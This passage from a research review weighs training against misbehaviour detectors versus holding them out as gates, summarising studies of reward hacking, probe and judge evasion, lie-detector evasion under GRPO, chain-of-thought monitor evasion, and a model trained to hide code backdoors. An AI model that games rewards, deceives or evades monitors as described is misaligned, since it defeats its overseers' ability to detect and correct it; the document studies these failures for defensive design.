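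Training could damage the probe even when the model did not learn to cheat. Wong and colleagues compared the probe's scores for the same text on activations from the original and trained models. When they used the loophole probe in runs with new random seeds, its scores fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores did not fall in repeats of the runs that had supplied the probe's training examples. A developer who reused the probe as a gate after training might therefore have a less sensitive detector.

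False alarms can have the same effect. In one run, a probe with a low threshold initially flagged about 60% of answers, although none was a cheat. By the end it flagged almost none, and the model's activations had shifted in the direction that lowered the probe's score. An uncertainty penalty could create a similar incentive, because uncertainty scores are often high for harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

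### Why random errors do less damage

Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real detectors that were equally or more accurate. The simulated detectors made random errors, so the model had no pattern in them to learn.

Consider the expected rewards with a 90%-accurate detector of this kind. A cheat earns 3.5 points but loses 3 points nine times out of ten:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

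An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and incurs a mistaken penalty 10% of the time:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore pay better. On these assumptions, the two options are equally good at a detector accuracy of 82.5%.

A real detector with the same average accuracy might catch one kind of cheat only, say, 30% of the time. That kind would then earn 3.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.6 points on average, and training would favour it. Accuracy measured before training doesn't reveal this problem, because the model may rarely produce that kind of cheat until training rewards it.

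Wong and colleagues also found this pattern with language-model judges. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the judge used in most experiments. Reasoning before the verdict helped one judge and hurt another.

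Evasion could also carry over to judges not used in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%, and that of three other judges dropped by 30% to 34%. The estimates are imprecise, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have avoided the problem. Still, a held-out detector adds less when it shares errors like these with the detector used in training.

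### How much influence the verdict should have

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's size, the detector's threshold, and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the detector's score. They measured the detector's influence as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps.

The ICML abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that detectors that leak more learning signal suppress cheating better but are evaded more often. The evidence for better suppression is stronger. Influence, the amount of signal leaked, had a correlation of −0.65 with the share of runs that cheated or collapsed. Its correlation with the drop in probe scores caused by shifting activations had a magnitude of only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

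When penalties were small or rare, models cheated despite them and had no need to evade the detector. Among penalties that grew with the detector's score, the largest caused 40% of runs to collapse into useless answers that avoided the penalty. Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations, probably because flagged answers were left out and gave the model no direct push towards a lower score. But the models could still learn cheats that the probe had missed from the start.

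The team then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical task, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In a biography task, it could earn more by inventing details. The improved designs used easier problems, lower detector thresholds, screening for probes, and a stronger judge model. The table shows how much each design reduced cheating compared with training without a detector.

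| Task and detector | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points |

The lower thresholds produced many false alarms. In a test before training, the improved medical probe flagged 48% of acceptable answers, compared with 10% at a stricter threshold. During training, these false alarms mainly waste answers. A deployed gate with the same threshold would send nearly half of acceptable answers to the mentor. Developers who use one detector for both purposes will therefore usually need two thresholds.

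The ICML abstract reports that the improved designs reduced cheating to 0%. But the later full paper reports only that cheating returned to its level before training in some settings, and that no method eliminated it without some loss of performance.

### When lie detectors produce honesty

A detector can also influence training through the people who label the data. Cundy and Gleave studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using 65,000 questions, each paired with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest.

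In one experiment, ordinary labellers were assumed to prefer a convincing lie to the truth, but an expert was assumed to review and reject any lie the detector flagged. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1 point. These values give an undetected lie a 73% chance of being chosen over the truth. The resulting choices were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train a language model with 8 billion parameters.

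The outcome depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught and on the training method. The two methods were GRPO, in which the model generates its own answers and learns which ones get the most reward, and DPO, in which it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Lies told by the final model |
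|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its answers. With GRPO, the rate jumped to over 85% when the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies. With DPO, the rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse.

A simple calculation suggests that the GRPO models had learned which lies would escape detection. If the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model can't influence which ones, a lie earns on average

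−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A random lie earns less on average than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever the detection rate t is above one third. At a detection rate of 57%, it earns only 0.29 points, yet the model lied 93% of the time because training with GRPO led it to lies that earned more than average.

The results also depended on the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty pushed the rate of lying towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The strength of the penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave warn that this protection may not carry over to reasoning models, whose developers now use ever weaker KL penalties.

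Cundy and Gleave found that a better reward model generally led to more lying at a given detection rate. This reward model learned directly from the assigned points, so it could distinguish detected from undetected lies more accurately. As reward models improve, developers may therefore need better detectors to maintain the same level of honesty.

The lie detector still had some use after the model had learned to evade it. In the model that lied 93% of the time, most lies scored just below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also recommend using a second, held-out detector to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

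In one variant of the experiment, the detector's verdict was final and no expert reviewed it. With a detector that caught 80% of lies and falsely flagged 1% of truthful answers, this would save 48,600 expert reviews. Results were similar to those with expert review until the detection rate rose above 90%, when lying became more common again. A detector this sensitive also flags many truthful answers, and the resulting low rewards give the model more information about what the detector reacts to. This result is preliminary and depends heavily on a single model that lied unusually often.

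### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues use an uncertainty score in training in another way, to decide when to hand over to a stronger judge. While a policy trains, their preference model supplies the reward and passes uncertain comparisons to the judge, DeepSeek-R1.

The preference model represents each comparison as a list of numbers, φ, with a total length of about 1. The uncertainty score is

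u = √(1 + 10v), where v = φᵀΣφ

Σ is a matrix calculated from the training data:

Σ⁻¹ = 0.001 × I + the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over all training comparisons

Here, I is the identity matrix, and p is the predicted probability that the first answer is better. The variance v is small when the training data contain many comparisons with a similar φ.

Suppose n training comparisons have exactly the same φ as a new one, the other training comparisons are unrelated to it, and p is 0.5 for each of the n. Then v = 1/(0.001 + 0.25n), and u is 2.24 when n is 10, 1.18 when n is 100, and 1.02 when n is 1,000. With a threshold of 1.30, the new comparison would go to the judge if n were less than about 58.

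During training, the policy generates four answers to each prompt. The graders compare all six pairs, and each answer's reward signal is its average advantage over the other three. Suppose the preference model overrates an answer and scores it 2 points above each of the others, so its signal is +2. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts count as +2, 0 or −2. If one of the answer's three comparisons goes to DeepSeek-R1, which rates the other answer higher, the signal falls to (2 + 2 − 2)/3 = 0.67. If all three go to DeepSeek-R1 and it rates the other answer higher each time, the signal falls to −2.

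A stronger judge can confirm that an unfamiliar answer is good, whereas the ensemble penalties that Hahami and colleagues analyse lower the scores of even good answers when the ensemble members disagree. Xu and colleagues' system is still mildly cautious, since it divides every predicted difference by u.

To test whether the uncertainty score helped select useful comparisons, Xu and colleagues also sent the judge the same number of comparisons chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which style can distract from content, and on its hardest comparisons.

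| Share sent to the judge | All, by uncertainty | All, at random | Hardest, by uncertainty | Hardest, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty was clearly better than choosing them at random, but the effect on trained policies was smaller and less certain. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, a policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons against an older GPT-4 model. Sending about 18% of training comparisons to the judge raised this to 29.8% when they were chosen by uncertainty score and 28.5% when they were chosen at random. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points in each direction, so they overlap. The uncertainty-based policies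 also scored higher at all three thresholds on AlpacaEval, a similar test, but by about a point or less.

### Why confident errors remain exploitable

If the preference model gets a comparison wrong but its uncertainty score is low, the comparison never reaches the judge. On the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, using the judge for everything improved accuracy by 34 percentage points, while sending it only the most uncertain 44% of all comparisons improved accuracy by 20.4 points. The smaller gain missed 40% of the possible improvement, which would have come from comparisons with scores below the threshold.

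These errors are hard to detect because the formula for u uses the features of the training comparisons and the model's predictions, but includes no measure of whether people's choices were correct. Suppose people regularly preferred longer answers to better ones in a thousand similar comparisons. The preference model would learn this mistake, and the large number of examples would make its uncertainty score low. Collecting more data of the same kind would lower the score further without correcting the mistake.

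As with a penalty, training then shifts the policy towards mistakes that the score misses, because the judge can correct only the ones the score flags. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, makes the general point that a reward model that is accurate on its original data may not be accurate on the answers an optimized policy produces. The judge may also receive fewer comparisons as the policy changes, even if the remaining errors are getting worse.

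Xu and colleagues' experiment was too short to settle how serious this problem is. Training made one pass through 19,456 prompts in 76 batches. In the programming experiments, Qwen3-4B typically needed 80 to 100 steps to find its loophole. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but a longer run would give a policy more opportunity to find confident errors.

An uncertainty score can also send the wrong cases to a better grader, because it doesn't measure how much that grader would help. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this by letting a better grader check a quarter of prompts. Choosing prompts by the gap between the first judge's scores achieved only 5% of the best possible gain. Choosing those where the judge gave the widest confidence intervals still achieved only 26%, and asking it for repeated judgements worked about as well.

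Developers could look for confident errors by also sending the judge a random sample of low-uncertainty comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' training run, a 5% sample would have meant roughly 5,000 extra checks. These would hardly change the rewards, since an answer that the preference model overrated at +2 and the judge would grade at −2 would still average +1.8. But the checks would show how often the judge and the preference model disagreed when uncertainty was low, and whether they disagreed more as training went on. The checks would still miss any mistake that both models made.

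## When is each arrangement the better choice, and can they be combined?

Researchers who have seen the same experiments disagree about whether to use a detector's output in training. Some would never do so, some would train on several detectors and keep others out of training, and some would decide case by case. They mostly discuss detectors of bad behaviour in language models, but their arguments also apply to uncertainty scores.

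### Keeping detectors out of training

The strictest version, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), is that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the technique they use to inspect how the model produced it. Training on a detector reduces the number of alarms whether or not the behaviour improves, so developers can no longer use the detector to find out which happened. Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI experiment with a monitor that read a coding model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When OpenAI trained the model against this monitor, the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

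The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a milder line in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal, and to treat monitoring as one of several layers of defence.

Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want, including training on ratings of final outputs. Whether a given measure stays useful when trained on is an empirical question. Training tends to find the easiest change that raises the reward. The detector has to be very robust if a model can get a high reward only by evading it, but if good behaviour is almost as easy to learn and brings almost as much reward, the detector only has to make evasion harder than behaving well. By this reasoning, an uncertainty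 penalty is safest where familiar plans get nearly as much reward as unfamiliar ones. Nanda also doubts that tools for reading a model's internals are reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, in which case developers would lose less by training on them.

### Training on some measures and holding others back

The post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that developers learn much less from a measure once they have trained on it, and concludes that they should divide their measures between training and evaluation. A held-out measure is useful only if its failures are largely independent of those of the measures used in training. Nanda expects that developers who train against a probe with fixed weights could probably train a fresh probe afterwards and get useful readings from it. If they instead retrain the probe every hundred steps, the model may end up with internal representations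 that no probe can read.

The post's best evidence is an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. Against a monitor that saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. Against a monitor that also saw the reasoning, it used the reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. Against both monitors at once, reasoning no longer improved its success rate. That is encouraging, but Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model, and a more capable one might evade both. The OpenAI monitor had an obvious gap by comparison, since it saw the model's reasoning but not its actions.

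*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also suggests that developers with enough diverse measures might safely train on all of them. Commenters objected that developers could only tell whether this had worked by using a held-out measure. They also warned that measures which look separate may be too correlated to serve as checks on one another. The author partly agrees, but would accept a less independent final test if that let developers train away much more bad behaviour.

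The post also recommends responding to an alarm with something more specific than a penalty, such as closing the loophole, or describing the mistake in words and training the model on the principle it broke. The equivalent for an uncertainty score is to collect more data where the score is high, as some robot-learning systems do using their mentors' corrections.

Even without a detector, developers can train a model to be easier to check. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. They sample several chains of thought for one prompt and compare the probability of an output after its own chain with its average probability after all of them. The reasoning was informative if these are 0.8 and 0.2, but not if both are 0.5. A second term keeps the model from changing what a given piece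 of reasoning leads to, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The share of answers that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and a monitor that took no part in this training caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheats therefore fell from about 85% of answers to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor is still unreliable, because it missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

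### Weighing the gain against the selection risk

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* gives a rule for deciding case by case. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while deceiving the developers. The post divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor can detect, and strong schemers that it can't. Training against the monitor removes the weak schemers, which makes both aligned models and strong schemers more likely.

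Let R be the factor by which training raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. After training, the probability of a strong schemer is

P(strong)/(P(strong) + R × P(aligned))

This is no higher than before if

R ≥ 1 + P(weak)/P(aligned)

In the post's example, 60% of models are weak schemers, 30% are aligned and 10% are strong schemers, so R must be at least 3 for training to be worthwhile. The post finds little evidence that training generalizes that well, and recommends against training. If 10% of models were weak schemers and 80% were aligned, R would need to be only 1.125. Frequent alarms are therefore a reason for more caution.

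The rule counts only strong schemers, which makes sense if a gate stops the weak ones. With R = 1, training raises the share of aligned models from 30% to 75% and the share of strong schemers from 10% to 25%. Developers without a gate would welcome this, since the total share of schemers falls from 70% to 25%. Developers with a working gate would see undetected scheming more than double. If a detected schemer costs a fraction k of what an undetected one costs, the two choices are equally bad when

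0.6k + 0.1 = 0.25

so training pays once k exceeds a quarter. The post makes the same exception for developers who are about to hand so much over to a model that even a weak schemer would be catastrophic.

R is hard to measure. The post suggests training on some monitors and evaluating on others, but a commenter doubts that developers have enough uncorrelated monitors to do this, and by default would keep monitors as far from training as possible. The commenter also warns that companies have an incentive to claim success, and that training on the most obvious monitor removes the evidence against that claim. The author replies that some failures, such as a model deliberately underperforming, are frequent and individually minor. Developers learn little from seeing these repeatedly, and a model without them is more useful for safety research.

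### A penalty from one score and a gate on another

Developers can combine the two arrangements by dividing the uncertainty scores between them, subtracting score A from the reward in training and using score B only for a held-out gate. In the earlier example of N harmful plans, score A had a 1% chance of missing each plan. Suppose score B has a 5% chance, independent of A, and neither score raises false alarms.

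With ten harmful plans, the penalized policy chooses a harmful one in 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of tasks. The gate catches 95% of these choices, so harm falls to 0.05 × 9.6% ≈ 0.5% and the mentor takes over in about 9% of tasks. Each cell below gives the harm rate, then the hand-off rate.

| Design | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on A, no gate | 9.6% / 0% | 63.4% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
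| No penalty, gate on A | 1% / 99% | 1% / 99% | 1% / 99% |
| Penalty on A, gate on B | 0.48% / 9.1% | 3.2% / 60.2% | 5.0% / 95.0% |
| Penalty on B, gate on A | 0.40% / 39.7% | 0.99% / 98.4% | 1.0% / 99.0% |
| No penalty, gate on both | 0.05% / 99.95% | 0.05% / 99.95% | 0.05% / 99.95% |

At N = 10, combining a penalty on A with a gate on B does half as much harm as a gate on A alone and requires less than a tenth as many hand-offs. With more than 22 harmful plans, the combination no longer does less harm than the gate on A. With a thousand, the penalty contributes almost nothing, and the system's safety depends almost entirely on score B.

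Developers who expect a wide search should therefore train on their less accurate score and hold back the more accurate one. With a narrow search, they can train on the more accurate score, which saves many hand-offs and does only slightly more harm. If mentors are almost free, which in this example means a cost below about 0.05 per hand-off when the familiar plan is worth 6, they should leave both scores out of training.

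### When both scores miss the same plans

The harm in the combined design is 9.6% multiplied by the probability that B misses a plan that A has already missed. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, that probability is

0.05 + 2.17ρ

The multiplier is large because A's misses are rare, so even a weak correlation means B shares many of them. The table uses correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured them between the errors of language-model judges. Those judges err more often than scores A and B do, so the results show only the rough size of the effect.

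| Correlation | Where it occurred | B misses what A missed | Harm, N = 10 | Hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed independence | 5% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.07 | A leading commercial judge and a small open one | 20% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.20 | Two small open judges | 48% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.42 | Leading judges from different companies | 96% | 9.2% | 0.4% |

As the correlation rises, hand-offs become rarer and harm becomes more common, so an operator who watched only the hand-off rate would think the system was improving.

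A second score isn't independent just because it comes from another company's model. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading judges from different companies were at least as strongly correlated as those of three judges from the same company. Changing the prompt style made no difference on one test set, and two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Pairing a leading judge with a much smaller one worked best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern across more than 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between models that shared a developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models, even if they were otherwise different.

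Differences in the early stages of training help somewhat. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models with separate pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, were more diverse than those that differed only in later fine-tuning, but all of them still agreed on many exploits. Scores that use different information are more promising. In CoinRun, a second score based on the agent's internal features would also have missed the coin, whatever its formula, whereas the raw image contained it.

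Developers can measure the overlap by collecting harmful cases that score A misses and counting how many B catches. If A misses 1% of harmful cases, they need about 6,000 cases to find 60 misses. If B also misses three of those 60, its true miss rate on such cases could still be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Developers should repeat the measurement after training, because evading one detector can weaken others, as it did with the language-model judges that Wong and colleagues tested.

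### One value for choosing and for deferring

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that maximizes a worst-case value and uses the same value to decide when to defer to its mentor.

The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from its actions. It updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then finds each policy's lowest value under any of these models and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. That value is Y, on a scale from 0 to 1.

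Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, respectively, and a familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.8, only the first two models count, and the agent chooses the new plan, with Y = 0.8. With β = 0.95, all three count. The new plan's worst case is now 0, so the agent chooses the familiar plan, with Y = 0.5.

To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, according to their probabilities. It uses them to compute X, the value of acting as the mentor would. It defers if Y = 0 or if X > Y + Z, where Z is a positive random number drawn anew each time. For example, if X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring.

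Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove a safety guarantee. Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

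Here w is the initial probability of a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999.

Until the event happens, the special model and the true one make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the same is true of the special model's. With β close enough to 1, the special model therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of 0, without the designers having to describe the event. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and if no plan has one, Y is 0 and the agent defers.

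This changes the case for keeping the gate's score out of the optimization. In the example of N harmful plans, each additional plan was another chance for the score to miss one. Here a single world-model rules out every plan that would cause the event, so searching more widely doesn't help the agent find an exception. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, however many plans it considers. Optimization can only exploit errors that exist, which is also why the perfect-filter theorem allows a policy to train inside its filter without any downside.

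The argument depends on the set of world-models containing the truth. Cohen and Hutter can assume this because their set includes every world-model that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory, but a set that large makes the agent computationally impractical to build. An ensemble of five networks is not guaranteed to contain the truth. If all five fail to predict the same danger, the worst-case value is too high, and the agent chooses the dangerous plan and does not defer. With a learned model, using the same value to choose plans and to decide when to defer means that a single error disables both protections.

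Even for the ideal agent, the proof gives no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor or how often it defers along the way. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of a catastrophe, so the mentor must be someone who won't cause one.

### What the choice depends on

A gate needs a mentor who can act in time, so the falling humanoid robot used a balancing controller rather than a person. A penalty is more useful when no such controller exists, because it can keep the policy out of the dangerous state. If help is quick and easy to get, a held-out gate avoids most of the selection pressure with little downside.

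Fewer false alarms are tolerable when harm can be reversed. Suppose developers add a gate on score B to the penalty on score A, ten harmful plans are available in one task out of twenty, and each hand-off costs 1. The gate prevents harm in about 0.45% of tasks. Harm costs 11 more than the familiar plan, so replacing it with a hand-off saves 10 each time. The gate is worthwhile if it raises false alarms in fewer than about 4.6% of the other tasks. If someone could repair the damage, so that harm cost only 2, the limit would be about 0.5%.

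For the penalty, the most important factor is how widely the policy searches. Short simulated runs that stay near recorded data give the policy few chances to find errors in the uncertainty score. Long reinforcement learning gives it many, as does a planner that compares hundreds of action sequences at every step. When the search is this broad, the most accurate score belongs in the gate that triggers handover. A second score is worth adding to the penalty only if it fails on different cases from the first, which developers have to test.

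Finally, the choice depends on whether the gate will always be available, because a policy trained without a penalty relies on it completely. In the example with ten plans, if the gate is unavailable 1% of the time, harm with a held-out gate on score A rises from 1% to 2%. With a penalty on A and a gate on B, harm rises only from 0.48% to 0.57%, because the policy already avoids most of the harmful plans. If the gate is certain to stay, developers can train the policy with it switched on, which improved the drone's flying. But they then need a simulator or recorded harm to reveal the gate's misses, or the policy may learn to exploit them.
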